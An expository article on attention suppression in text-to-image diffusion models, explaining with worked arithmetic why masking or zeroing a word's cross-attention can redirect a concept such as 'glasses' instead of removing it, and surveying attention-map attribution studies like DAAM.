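# Attention suppression in image diffusion models: why steering away from a concept can move it instead of removing it

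## How a prompt controls an image, and where attention can be suppressed

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image make images from written descriptions, called prompts. Inside the model, cross-attention links the words of the prompt to places in the image. A word's links are strongest roughly where the thing it names is taking shape. Attention suppression weakens some of these links to keep an unwanted object, style or kind of content (the target concept) out of the image.

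People want to turn a concept down directly inside the model because ruling it out in the prompt often fails. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave image generators pairs of prompts, one asking for a thing and one ruling it out, as in "a desk without a lamp". In 8 to 19% of the pairs the thing appeared in both pictures, and in a further 9 to 25% the negated prompt only weakened it. Most of the other pairs were hard to classify, because the thing came out faintly even when the prompt asked for it. Negating an attribute often fails too. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eleven models and found that accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". They also gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder built to handle negation,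 but its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so for that model at least, a better text encoder does not solve the problem.

### From noise to an image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, which has two separately trained parts. The first, an autoencoder, compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 1, a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 64 × 64 positions. The second part, the diffusion model, works only on latents, so it needs far less computation than one that works on pixels.

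To train it, researchers take the latent z₀ of a captioned picture and mix in random noise ε:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As the step number t rises, aₜ falls from almost 1 (a nearly clean latent) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise). The network receives zₜ, t and the caption, and is trained to predict the added noise ε by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and ε.

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise with no picture underneath. At each step the network predicts the noise, ε̂, and a procedure called a sampler uses this prediction to estimate the finished latent, then adds back slightly less noise than before:

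ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

This is the DDIM sampler, a common choice. Early estimates of ẑ₀ are blurry, and each step corrects the previous estimate. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) ran 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other studies use 30, and some of the newer models that Elfatairy and colleagues tested need only 4.

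Yi and colleagues found that the overall shape of the image settles in the early steps and that texture and detail come later. When they switched off the text for the last 20 of the 50 steps, the pictures stayed almost identical to the originals (0.996 on a similarity score where 1 means identical). Switching it off for the last 40 steps lowered the score to 0.838. So a prompt has most of its effect early, and an intervention that begins late acts on an object whose outline already exists.

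Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and the larger SDXL predict the noise with a U-Net. This network shrinks the latent in stages, from 64 × 64 positions down to 8 × 8 in Stable Diffusion 1, and then enlarges it again, so that it handles both the whole scene and small details. *One-to-More* (2026) describes the U-Net's blocks as containing a residual block, which processes the image features locally; a self-attention module, which lets image positions exchange information; and a cross-attention module, which brings in the text. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches.

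### What the network receives from the prompt

Before the prompt reaches the U-Net, a separate network called the text encoder splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder always outputs 77 embeddings. For "a man without glasses", they represent one start token, four word tokens and 72 end-of-text tokens that fill the remaining places.

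The end-of-text tokens that pad a prompt also carry meaning. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) traces this to two design choices in CLIP. The encoder reads from left to right, so each embedding can draw only on its own token and those before it, and it has no mask to keep meaning out of the padding. The embedding of "man" therefore holds nothing about glasses mentioned later in the prompt, whereas every end-of-text token can draw on the whole prompt. Yi and colleagues tested how much this matters by swapping the end-of-text tokens between pairs of prompts. The resulting images matched the prompt that supplied the end-of-text tokens better than the prompt that supplied the words, especially in the shape of the main object.

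This does not hold for every model. *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced the padding with padding from an empty prompt and found that Stable Diffusion 2 produced nearly the same images. In SDXL, the words and the actual end-of-text token drew strong attention to the main parts of the image, but the padding after them did not. These models still contain a summary of the prompt, but in fewer places.

### Cross-attention and self-attention

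In a cross-attention layer, each image position collects information from the tokens. The layer first computes three sets of vectors by multiplying its inputs with learned matrices. Queries (Q) come from the image features, one for each position, and express what the position is looking for. Keys (K) come from the token embeddings and express what each token can be matched with. Values (V) also come from the token embeddings, and hold the content that a token adds where it matches. The layer then computes

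A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), with output AV,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. For image position i and token j, this means

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the query and key point in similar directions, and the sum in the denominator runs over all 77 tokens. The output at position i is the sum of the value vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight Aᵢⱼ. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the intuition that queries and keys control where a token acts, and values control the shape and appearance it adds.

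The softmax runs over tokens at each image position, not over positions. At a 64 × 64 stage, A has 4,096 rows, one for each position, and 77 columns, one for each token. Each row sums to 1, so changing one token's score at a position also changes the other tokens' weights there. Each column is one token's cross-attention map, which shows where in the image a word such as "glasses" is active. A column's total isn't fixed, so a word can have high weights across the whole image or low weights everywhere.

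Most of the attention goes to the start token, which comes before the prompt and so carries none of its meaning. Yi and colleagues measured average weights above 0.9 on this token. The words and end-of-text tokens share the rest. A bright patch on a map of "glasses" is therefore bright only relative to the rest of that map and may still represent a small weight.

A U-Net has many cross-attention layers, each with several parallel "heads" that compute their own A, and all of them run again at every step, so there is no single map. The maps in research papers are usually averages. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) average only to display the maps, and keep the heads separate when they edit an image. The "prominent region", where the map of the target concept is strongest, therefore depends somewhat on which layers, heads and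 steps are averaged.

Self-attention uses the same formula, but its queries, keys and values all come from the image features. At a 64 × 64 stage, its map has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with one weight for every pair of positions. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) notes that these weights can affect layout and the details of shapes. A position that doesn't receive content from the token "glasses" can still take up features through self-attention from a neighbouring position that does.

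### Guidance and the negative prompt

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the caption at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. During generation the network makes two predictions at each step, one for the prompt p and one for an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

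ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(p) − ε(∅))

When the guidance scale s is 1, this equals the prediction for the prompt. Yi and colleagues used 7.5. Some papers write the same rule as (1 + w) · ε(p) − w · ε(∅), with s = 1 + w.

A negative prompt is a text n that names what should not appear. It takes the place of the empty prompt:

ε̂ = ε(n) + s · (ε(p) − ε(n))

With s = 7.5 this equals 7.5 · ε(p) − 6.5 · ε(n), so each step moves towards the prompt and away from "glasses". Both predictions start from the same noisy latent, but *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) stresses that they are combined only in the subtraction. The prediction for n has its own attention maps, computed without p as an input.

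A negative prompt is therefore different from a prompt that contains a negation. In "a man without glasses", the word "glasses" is part of p, so guidance amplifies whatever it contributes.

### Where one can intervene

Concept erasure means changing a model or its sampling so that it no longer produces a target concept. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) sorts erasure methods by the component they act on. A method can act at five places along the path from prompt to image.

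1. The prompt embedding. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, put the embeddings of the unwanted word and of all end-of-text tokens into one matrix and split it into components of different strength σ. They multiply each strength by e^(−σ), which all but deletes the strongest components, on the assumption that these hold the unwanted content.

2. The attention weights. Hertz and colleagues multiply the map of a chosen token by a number between −2 and 2 after the softmax and leave the other maps alone. Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024), in *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, act before the softmax: they add −∞ to a token's score wherever it should have no influence, which makes its weight there exactly zero. Their aim was to keep colours on the right objects, but the same mask can block an unwanted word.

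3. The attention output. Here the weights stay as they are and the edit applies to AV. Normalized Attention Guidance, from Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, pushes the output for the prompt away from the output for a negative prompt and then limits its size. They designed it partly for models that run in very few steps, where ordinary negative prompts break down. A refinement in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) subtracts only what lies at right angles to the wanted content, to avoid damaging it.

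4. The guidance term, by means of a negative prompt.

5. The model's own weights. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) first locates the image areas that belong to a concept, then trains the model so that the concept's tokens receive little attention there. Because this can harm the model's ability to remove noise at all, the method adds ordinary diffusion training on the rest of the image.

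Attention suppression means lowering the target's attention weights, either during generation or by retraining. Attention steering is any change to attention weights or outputs during generation, for whatever purpose. In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) argue that changing a model's weights usually requires example prompts or images for each concept, can damage unrelated concepts and is hard to undo once the model is in use. They favour methods that work only during sampling, and propose one, so they are not neutral.

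### The prominent-region problem

Suppose someone asks Stable Diffusion for "a man without glasses" and gets a man with glasses. The attention map for "glasses" is brightest around his eyes. Reducing attention to that word, either everywhere or only in that region, may remove the glasses, but the end-of-text tokens also carry information about them. Li and colleagues found that deleting the embedding of "glasses" alone left them on the man's face. Even the prompt "a man" often produces glasses, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to training pictures of men in glasses whose captions don't mention them. When someone cuts the strongest link between a concept and the image, the content can therefore survive through another token, in another place, or as an attribute of another object. We call this redirection. The prominent-region problem is telling when cutting the strongest link removes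 the content and when it only redirects it.

"Prominent-region problem" is a descriptive label for several related findings that have no settled name in the literature. Ban and colleagues use "reverse activation" for what happens when a negative prompt, applied too early, produces an object that would otherwise have been absent. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) borrows the "white bear phenomenon" from psychology to describe models that draw what they are prompted to leave out. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) use "erasure evasion" for an erased "vehicle" that returns when the prompt contains "car", and "attribute leakage" when, for example, the blue of an erased couch appears on a potted plant. These findings need not share a cause. Some concern a single word in a single prompt and others a retrained model, so a result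 about one is at most weak evidence about the other.

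## What the arithmetic of attention predicts when a word or region is suppressed

There are two ways to suppress attention between the word "glasses" and a man's face, and they differ in how much of the concept remains. The softmax formula alone explains why.

### Masking a word and zeroing it

At a single image position, let Aⱼ be the attention weight of the target token (say, "glasses"), vⱼ its value vector, and o the layer's output.

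Masking acts before the softmax. It sets the target's score to −∞, so the target's term vanishes from the denominator. The other scores stay as they were, but they now share a smaller denominator, and every other token m gains weight by the same factor:

A′ₘ = Aₘ / (1 − Aⱼ)

Zeroing acts after the softmax. It sets Aⱼ to 0 and leaves the other weights alone, so the row no longer sums to 1. The two outputs are

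masking: o′ = (o − Aⱼvⱼ) / (1 − Aⱼ)

zeroing: o″ = o − Aⱼvⱼ

They point in the same direction and differ only in length. To see what this means for the glasses, suppose that only three tokens matter at this position and that a single number can express how much glasses content each value vector carries.

| | "man" | "glasses" | end-of-text | Total glasses content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content carried by the value vector | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | |
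| Weights, no suppression | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Weights after masking "glasses" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Weights after zeroing "glasses" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Neither operation removes all the glasses content, because the end-of-text tokens also carry some. Masking leaves more of it, since those tokens take up half of the freed weight. Zeroing leaves less, but it also weakens everything else the prompt contributes. For example, "man" keeps a weight of 0.3, compared with 0.5 under masking. The glasses content is exactly 0.30 under both operations when divided by the total attention weight that remains.

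Masking a token lowers the content at a position only if that token carries more of it than the average there. Otherwise, masking can raise the content. In this example, masking "man" would raise the glasses content from 0.58 to 0.83.

Hertz and colleagues scale a token's map after the softmax by a multiplier that can be negative, so it can suppress the token's content more than zeroing the map does. With a multiplier c on "glasses", the total is 0.18 + 0.4c, which reaches zero at c = −0.45. In a real model, this cancellation works only to the extent that the value vectors of "glasses" and the end-of-text tokens point the same way, which a single number for "content" doesn't capture.

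Both operations are in use, mostly for placing objects. *MaskAttn-SDXL* (2025) adds a mask before the softmax, with a separate on-off decision for each token at each position. *Localized Text-to-Image Generation For Free via Cross Attention Control* (He, Salakhutdinov and Kolter, 2023) multiplies the map by a location mask after the softmax, without rescaling the rows. It leaves special tokens, such as the start and end-of-text tokens, active everywhere. If this scheme were used to remove glasses, the end-of-text token could still carry the concept into the image.

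*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two operations. Masking subtracted 10 from a token's score before the softmax, which would shrink a weight of 0.4 to about 0.00003. Zeroing set the token's value vector to zero, which has the same effect on the output as setting its weight to zero. In FLUX.1, an average of four scores for image quality and faithfulness to the prompt fell by 0.19% with masking and 0.71% with zeroing. In Z-Image, another diffusion transformer, it fell by 0.36% and 0.58%, respectively. The smaller drops with masking fit the formulas, since masking replaces the token's contribution with an average of the other tokens, while zeroing puts nothing in its place. But the experiment doesn't show which operation removes a concept better, because it targeted attention sinks,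 which are tokens that draw heavy attention whatever they mean.

### Where the freed weight goes

The invented example leaves out the start token, which takes most of the attention in Stable Diffusion. If that token has a weight of 0.9 and no glasses content, and the other three weights shrink to 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03, the glasses content is 0.058 without suppression, 0.019 after masking and 0.018 after zeroing. Masking gives nearly the same result as zeroing because 94% of the freed weight goes to the start token. About a third of the content survives either way, nearly all of it because the end-of-text tokens already carried it.

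Some methods for stopping models from reproducing their training images specify where the freed attention weight should go. One method, described by Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, masks the end-of-text and padding tokens and raises the start token's score. The method in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) first spreads attention more evenly, then scales up the attention to the prompt's words and scales down the attention to the padding. It exempts the first end-of-text token from this reduction to keep some of the prompt's context.

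Another approach, used in *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025), is to insert an extra token beside the target, so that the two compete in the softmax wherever the unwanted content would appear. If such a token had the same score as "glasses" in the three-token example and carried no glasses content, the total would fall from 0.58 to 0.41. For the total to fall lower than it does with masking, the extra token's value vector would have to point away from glasses.

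A token's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) masked the most-attended position in a middle layer of Stable Diffusion 3, choosing it separately for each head and step. Its share of attention fell from 9.5% to almost nothing, but the match between image and prompt did not measurably change. The token with the brightest attention map may therefore be the wrong one to suppress.

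### Why a word does not simply move to another place

In a single cross-attention layer, the softmax runs over tokens separately at each image position, so suppressing a word in one region does not raise its weight in another. Masking "glasses" around the man's eyes changes only the rows for those positions. The weight of "glasses" on a table in the corner of the picture stays the same, and the word's total over the image falls.

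The same independence makes it harder to place objects. In *Training-Free Location-Aware Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Mao and Wang (2023) raised a word's scores inside a chosen box, but the object could still appear outside it. They also had to set the word's scores outside the box to −∞.

If glasses do turn up somewhere new, something other than this softmax must have caused it. Self-attention is one candidate, because its softmax runs over positions, so the fluid picture is right there. Suppose a position on an unwanted object gives 0.6 of its self-attention to the rest of that object, 0.3 to a similar object elsewhere and 0.1 to plain background. Blocking the unwanted object raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the position now draws mainly on the similar object. *Attentive Eraser* (2024), a tool for deleting objects from existing pictures, reports this failure, with incomplete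 removal where the background contains something similar to the object.

Self-attention can also undo a cross-attention mask by bringing glasses features back in from just outside the masked region. *ReState* (2026), another removal tool, prevents this by stopping every position, including the background, from attending to the object's positions. It changes 70 self-attention layers of SDXL and leaves cross-attention untouched, whereas suppressing just the word changes only cross-attention.

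The other candidate is the passage from one denoising step to the next. Suppression at one step changes the latent, and the network computes the next step's queries from that latent, so every row of the map may change, including rows that nobody edited. The formula does not determine the direction of the change. The object may fade further without its outline, or the prompt, which still names it, may bring it back once the suppression ends. *AdaEraser* (2026) compared self-attention maps in the object's region with and without removal. The maps were similar in the early steps, when they mostly reflect coarse outlines, and diverged as the object disappeared. In this case, then, the network adapted towards removal.

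### Penalties on the peak, the sum and a masked area

Many steering methods never edit the weights. They compute a penalty, or loss L, from the attention maps and shift the latent in the direction that lowers it:

z′ₜ = zₜ − α∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the shift. The attention that remains depends on which positions the loss covers. For example, an invented map for "glasses" might have only four positions, with values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.9.

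A peak penalty uses only the largest value, L = max aᵢ. Pushing 0.9 down to 0.3 makes 0.7 the new peak and leaves a total of 1.3, or 68% of the original. To someone comparing the brightest spot before and after, the glasses seem to have moved to the second position, although nothing there has changed. If the method continues until no position exceeds 0.3, 47% of the total still remains. The shift acts on the whole latent, so it can also cause real movement by raising attention at other positions, and the loss doesn't increase as long as they stay below the peak.

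A sum penalty, L = Σ aᵢ, counts every position, so weight that appears somewhere else adds to the loss. It has trouble with small objects because high weights at a few positions barely raise the average over the map. On a 16 × 16 map, four positions at 0.9 and zeros elsewhere average only 0.014, and four positions may be enough to produce a pair of glasses.

A masked penalty sums only the values inside a chosen region R. If R contains the first two positions, driving them to zero leaves 0.3, or 16% of the original total. If the value at the third position then rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss would still be zero. A masked penalty therefore suits someone who wants glasses on the table but not on the man, but it is a poor choice for removing glasses from the whole image.

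The peak penalty has a well-known counterpart that works in the opposite direction. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, wanted to make missing objects appear. Given "a cat and a frog", Stable Diffusion often draws the cat and forgets the frog. Their method averages the 16 × 16 cross-attention maps, discards the start token and applies a new softmax to the rest. For each object word s it then computes

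Lₛ = 1 − max(Aₛ)

and shifts the latent to reduce the largest of these losses, so that the most neglected word gains a strong peak somewhere. It does this for the first 25 of 50 steps. At three early points it repeats the shift until the weakest word's peak reaches 0.05, then 0.5, then 0.8, with at most 20 repeats each time.

In a survey by Chefer and colleagues, 65 people chose the method's images over those of three alternatives 77 to 91% of the time. Before the researchers smoothed the attention maps, however, the method could meet its target for "crown" with a tiny patch on a rabbit's head, without producing a full crown. An object can therefore be missing even when attention to its word has a high peak, and by the same reasoning it could be present when the peak is low. Chefer and colleagues suggest that requiring low attention for a word might handle negation, but they did not test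 this.

Sueyoshi and Matsubara (2023), in *Predicated Diffusion*, explain why the two directions are not symmetrical. They treat the weight at each position as the degree to which "there is a dog here" is true. "There is a dog" then needs only one position where this holds, and "there is no dog" needs every position to lack one. They show that the loss in Attend-and-Excite is a version of the first statement. For the second they derive

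L = −Σ log(1 − aᵢ)

This is a sum penalty, so it acts on every position, but it acts most strongly on the peak. In the four-position map, its slope is 10 at the value 0.9, 3.3 at 0.7 and about 1.1 at 0.1. Sueyoshi and Matsubara saw no clear advantage over a negative prompt when they used it to remove snow from pictures of polar bears. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) still builds on their framework, though for getting objects and attributes right rather than for removing them.

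### Four possible outcomes

The arithmetic allows four outcomes when someone suppresses "glasses" on the man's face. Telling them apart requires at least a second picture, generated without suppression from the same starting noise.

| Outcome | What the picture shows | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | No glasses anywhere, and no trace of them on other objects | The result holds for many different starting noises |
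| Survival through another token | Glasses still on the face, although the word has no weight anywhere in the image | They disappear when one also suppresses the end-of-text tokens |
| Survival in another place | A bare face, but glasses on the table or on another person | The unsuppressed picture shows whether they were there before |
| Transfer to another object | No glasses, but their frame, shine or colour on something else | The unsuppressed picture lacks that feature on the same object |

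The second row specifies "anywhere in the image" because, if "glasses" is masked only around the eyes, surviving glasses could come from the end-of-text tokens or, through self-attention, from neighbouring positions. Masking the word at every position, layer and step prevents the neighbours from supplying its content. Besides the end-of-text tokens, the remaining possible source is the model's tendency to draw glasses on men unprompted, which a picture made from "a man" with the same starting noise would reveal.

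If glasses appear in another place, the attention map from the unsuppressed run helps to find the cause. If that place was already bright in the map, the suppression missed it. If it was dark, the glasses are new there, and repeating the run with self-attention blocked between the two places shows whether they still appear.

The shape of the target's attention map after suppression does not reliably show whether the target is gone from the picture, so someone has to check the picture itself. In unmodified Stable Diffusion, Chefer and colleagues found that when the model left out a frog, the frog's map highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, so a scattered map went with a missing object. In models retrained to erase a concept, Saha and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with attention scattered when the erasure had failed and concentrated when it had worked.

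Even then, counting whether the object appears can mislead. Sueyoshi and Matsubara asked human judges to record separately whether an object was missing and whether it had merged with another one. They tested Composable Diffusion, which combines separate noise predictions for each object, on 400 prompts naming two objects. At least one object was missing in 44.5% of its images, or 82.3% when merged objects also counted as missing. Anyone testing suppression would similarly have to choose whether to count glasses that had fused with a hat as removed.

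## Attribution studies: how well attention maps show where a concept is

To suppress "glasses" in one region of a picture, a method must first find that region, usually from the word's attention map. The map is a good guide if its bright area matches the object and the attention there makes the object appear. Researchers have measured the match many times since 2022. They have done much less to test whether the attention causes the object to appear, and a good match doesn't establish that it does.

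### How DAAM builds a map

Many later studies start from DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang, Liu and colleagues developed in *What the DAAM* (2022) to find out which parts of an image each word influences most. They used the attention weights, which the model computes anyway, after considering two standard approaches. Computing gradients would have needed a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel, across all the steps. Changing the input slightly and comparing the pictures didn't work because even minor changes produced very different images.

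For one word, the method has four steps:

1. Generate the image and save the word's cross-attention weights from every head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge each of these maps to the size of the image, using an interpolation that fills in smooth values between the grid points.
3. Add up all the enlarged maps.
4. To get a yes-or-no mask, keep the positions whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total on the map.

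In symbols, with F̃ for an enlarged map, t for the step, l for the layer and h for the head:

D(x, y) = Σ F̃ₜ,ₗ,ₕ(x, y)

mask(x, y) = 1 if D(x, y) ≥ τ · max D, and 0 otherwise

The maps need little further normalization before they are added, since the softmax already keeps every weight between 0 and 1. The last step normalizes each position against the word's own peak, so every word gets a mask, however little attention it receives. The mask shows where a word's attention is strongest, but it can't show whether the picture contains what the word names.

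### The segmentation test

Tang and colleagues checked the masks against hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 200 images generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 of the images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For the other 100, they randomly swapped the nouns in such captions to describe scenes the model had probably never seen. For each countable noun in a caption, two annotators outlined the matching object if it appeared in the image.

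The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the mask and the outline share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The table gives average IoU in percent, for the 80 object classes labelled in COCO and for all nouns. STEGO is a segmentation network trained without outlines. Mask2Former and CLIPSeg were trained on outlined objects, Mask2Former only on the 80 COCO classes.

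| Method | COCO captions, 80 classes | COCO captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |

DAAM did well for a method not trained for segmentation, although it used the prompt and STEGO did not. But at a score of 64.8, a mask the same size as the object covers only about 79% of it. Suppressing a word only inside such a mask would miss about a fifth of the object and disturb an equal area around it.

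The test also covers only nouns whose objects appear in the image, so it can't show what the map looks like for a missing object, such as Chefer and colleagues' frog. Maps of missing objects are the ones that matter after suppression.

### Words that share the same space

Suppressing one word is complicated because the words in a prompt often share parts of the image. Tang and colleagues measured how much the words' masks overlap, using 1,000 COCO prompts and about 8,000 pairs of grammatically related words. Unrelated words from the same prompt had an average IoU of 47.5%, compared with 38.2% for two nouns joined by "and" and 66.6% for two words that refer to the same thing.

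Some overlaps were uneven. A verb's mask covered 76% of its object's mask, but the object's mask covered only 46% of the verb's. In "a man wearing glasses", "wearing" is therefore probably active over the glasses too. This overlap should do little harm with CLIP's left-to-right encoder, because "wearing" comes before "glasses" and so can't carry its meaning, though a word after "glasses" could.

An adjective's mask tends to spread beyond its noun's. On average, 78% of a noun's mask lay inside its adjective's mask, but only 62% of the adjective's mask lay inside the noun's. To see whether this affects the picture, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". They held all the cross-attention maps fixed to preserve the layout, a technique from Hertz and colleagues. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the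 shovel. Identical maps produced different content, as one would expect if the maps control where a token acts and the value vectors control what it adds. The experiment doesn't show whether the shed changed because of the adjective itself or because of the word "shed", whose embedding can draw on everything before it.

Similar objects are harder still to separate. In 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", both objects appeared in 52% of the images when they belonged to the same category and in 61% when they did not. Their masks overlapped by an average of 46.7% for same-category pairs and 22.9% for the others. Accuracy was above 70% for pairs with little overlap and between 9.8% and 36% for pairs with a lot. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) offers the explanation that words with similar embeddings tend to have similar attention maps, more so early in generation than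 late. This follows from the attention formula, since similar embeddings give similar keys, which get similar scores from every image position. By the same reasoning, if a prompt mentions both "glasses" and "sunglasses", suppressing one probably leaves the other active in much the same place.

### Layers and heads

DAAM adds up attention maps of very different resolutions. In a 512 × 512 image, each cell of a 64 × 64 map covers 8 × 8 pixels, while each cell of an 8 × 8 map covers 64 × 64 pixels, enough to hold a whole pair of glasses on a distant face.

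Attention maps can be too coarse to help with segmentation. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Visual Perception*, fed cross-attention maps to a segmentation network built on Stable Diffusion. The network scored 48.0 without the maps, 47.8 with maps from the 8 × 8 middle of the U-Net, and 48.7 with maps from the downsampling and upsampling halves together.

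Finer maps aren't always better, though. Chefer and colleagues used only the 16 × 16 maps because earlier work had found that these held the most meaning. He and Yao (2025) suggest in *Conceptrol* that blocks near the network's input and output, where the maps are finest, may respond more to noise than to objects. But Tang and colleagues found that every resolution improved DAAM's masks. These findings can both be true because DAAM sums over 30 steps, which would average out much of the noise in any single fine map.

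Heads within a layer differ as well. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scored each head by how strongly it responds to words for categories such as animals. A follow-up, *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026), generated 100 pictures of single animals with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 128 cross-attention heads. DAAM's masks reached an IoU of 75.4%. The 30 heads most relevant to animals reached 77.7% on their own, and the 30 least relevant reached only 61.7%. No doubt these scores are higher than Tang and colleagues' partly because a single animal is an easy target.

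In one of their examples, the model was given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" and drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The attention heads for animals highlighted the animal, the heads for electronics highlighted the device, and the average over all heads highlighted both. A single word can therefore correspond to two objects at once, and a method that suppresses it only where attention is strongest may leave the other object untouched.

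### Sharpening the map with self-attention

Cross-attention often marks only the most telling part of an object. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *From Text to Mask*, found that the map for "person" tends to miss the body. Their remedy uses self-attention, which links positions that look alike. They multiply the two maps:

refined map = S² · C

C is the cross-attention map, averaged over several coarse layers. S is the self-attention map from one fine layer, and the exponent means that C is multiplied by S twice. Each multiplication replaces a position's value with a weighted average of the values at the positions it attends to. Suppose the map for "glasses" is 0.8 on a lens, 0.2 on the frame and 0.1 on the cheek. If 0.6 of the frame's self-attention goes to the lens, 0.3 to the frame itself and 0.1 to the cheek, one multiplication raises the frame's value from 0.2 to 0.55.

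Xiao and colleagues tested this on real photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, a benchmark with 20 kinds of objects. They added some noise to each photograph and ran the network once with a prompt listing the objects in the photograph. The average IoU was 61.7% with cross-attention alone and 72.7% with the refined map. A standard clean-up of the edges raised these scores to 67.1% and 74.4%, respectively.

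Replacing the category names with richer descriptions also helped. Using "person with clothes" for "person" raised the score for people from 45.2% to 56.9%. Adding background words such as "railway" and "track" raised the score for trains from 75.2% to 82.2%, because these words took attention on the rails away from "train". So the shape of a word's map depends partly on what else the prompt mentions. The method still failed when a photograph contained similar things, such as a cat and a dog.

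The refined map is useful for outlining an object but less useful for showing where the word acts, because self-attention has filled in some of the bright area. If a person's body is dark on the original map, masking the word "person" there can't remove much. The information that forms the body must come mostly from elsewhere, perhaps from neighbouring positions or other tokens. However, Xiao and colleagues used finished photographs, so their result shows only how the network recognizes a body, and the network may generate one differently.

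### Why brightness is hard to compare

A word's brightness at one position also depends on how much attention the other tokens get there. *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two distortions. The first is that foreground words get far more attention than background words. In one example, the lowest value for "cat" was almost as high as the highest value for "grass". The second is that special tokens, such as the start token, get more attention in some places than in others.

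An invented example shows how the second distortion can mislead:

| Position | Special token | "cat" | "grass" | "grass" as a share of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 20% |
| Lawn | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 80% |

The raw map for "grass" is brighter on the cat's face than on the lawn. Meng and colleagues correct for this by leaving out the special tokens and rescaling the remaining words' attention values to add up to 1 at each position, as in the last column. They also give more weight to heads and layers that contribute more to the output. On Pascal VOC, the two corrections together raised the average IoU from 44.3% to 60.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51.1% to 65.6% in SDXL.

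These corrections can hide information needed to suppress a concept. Meng and colleagues treat padding tokens as meaningless and drop them, but Yi and colleagues showed that padding helps shape the main object in Stable Diffusion. A corrected map can therefore outline an object more accurately while leaving out some of the tokens that shape it.

### Measuring the map block by block

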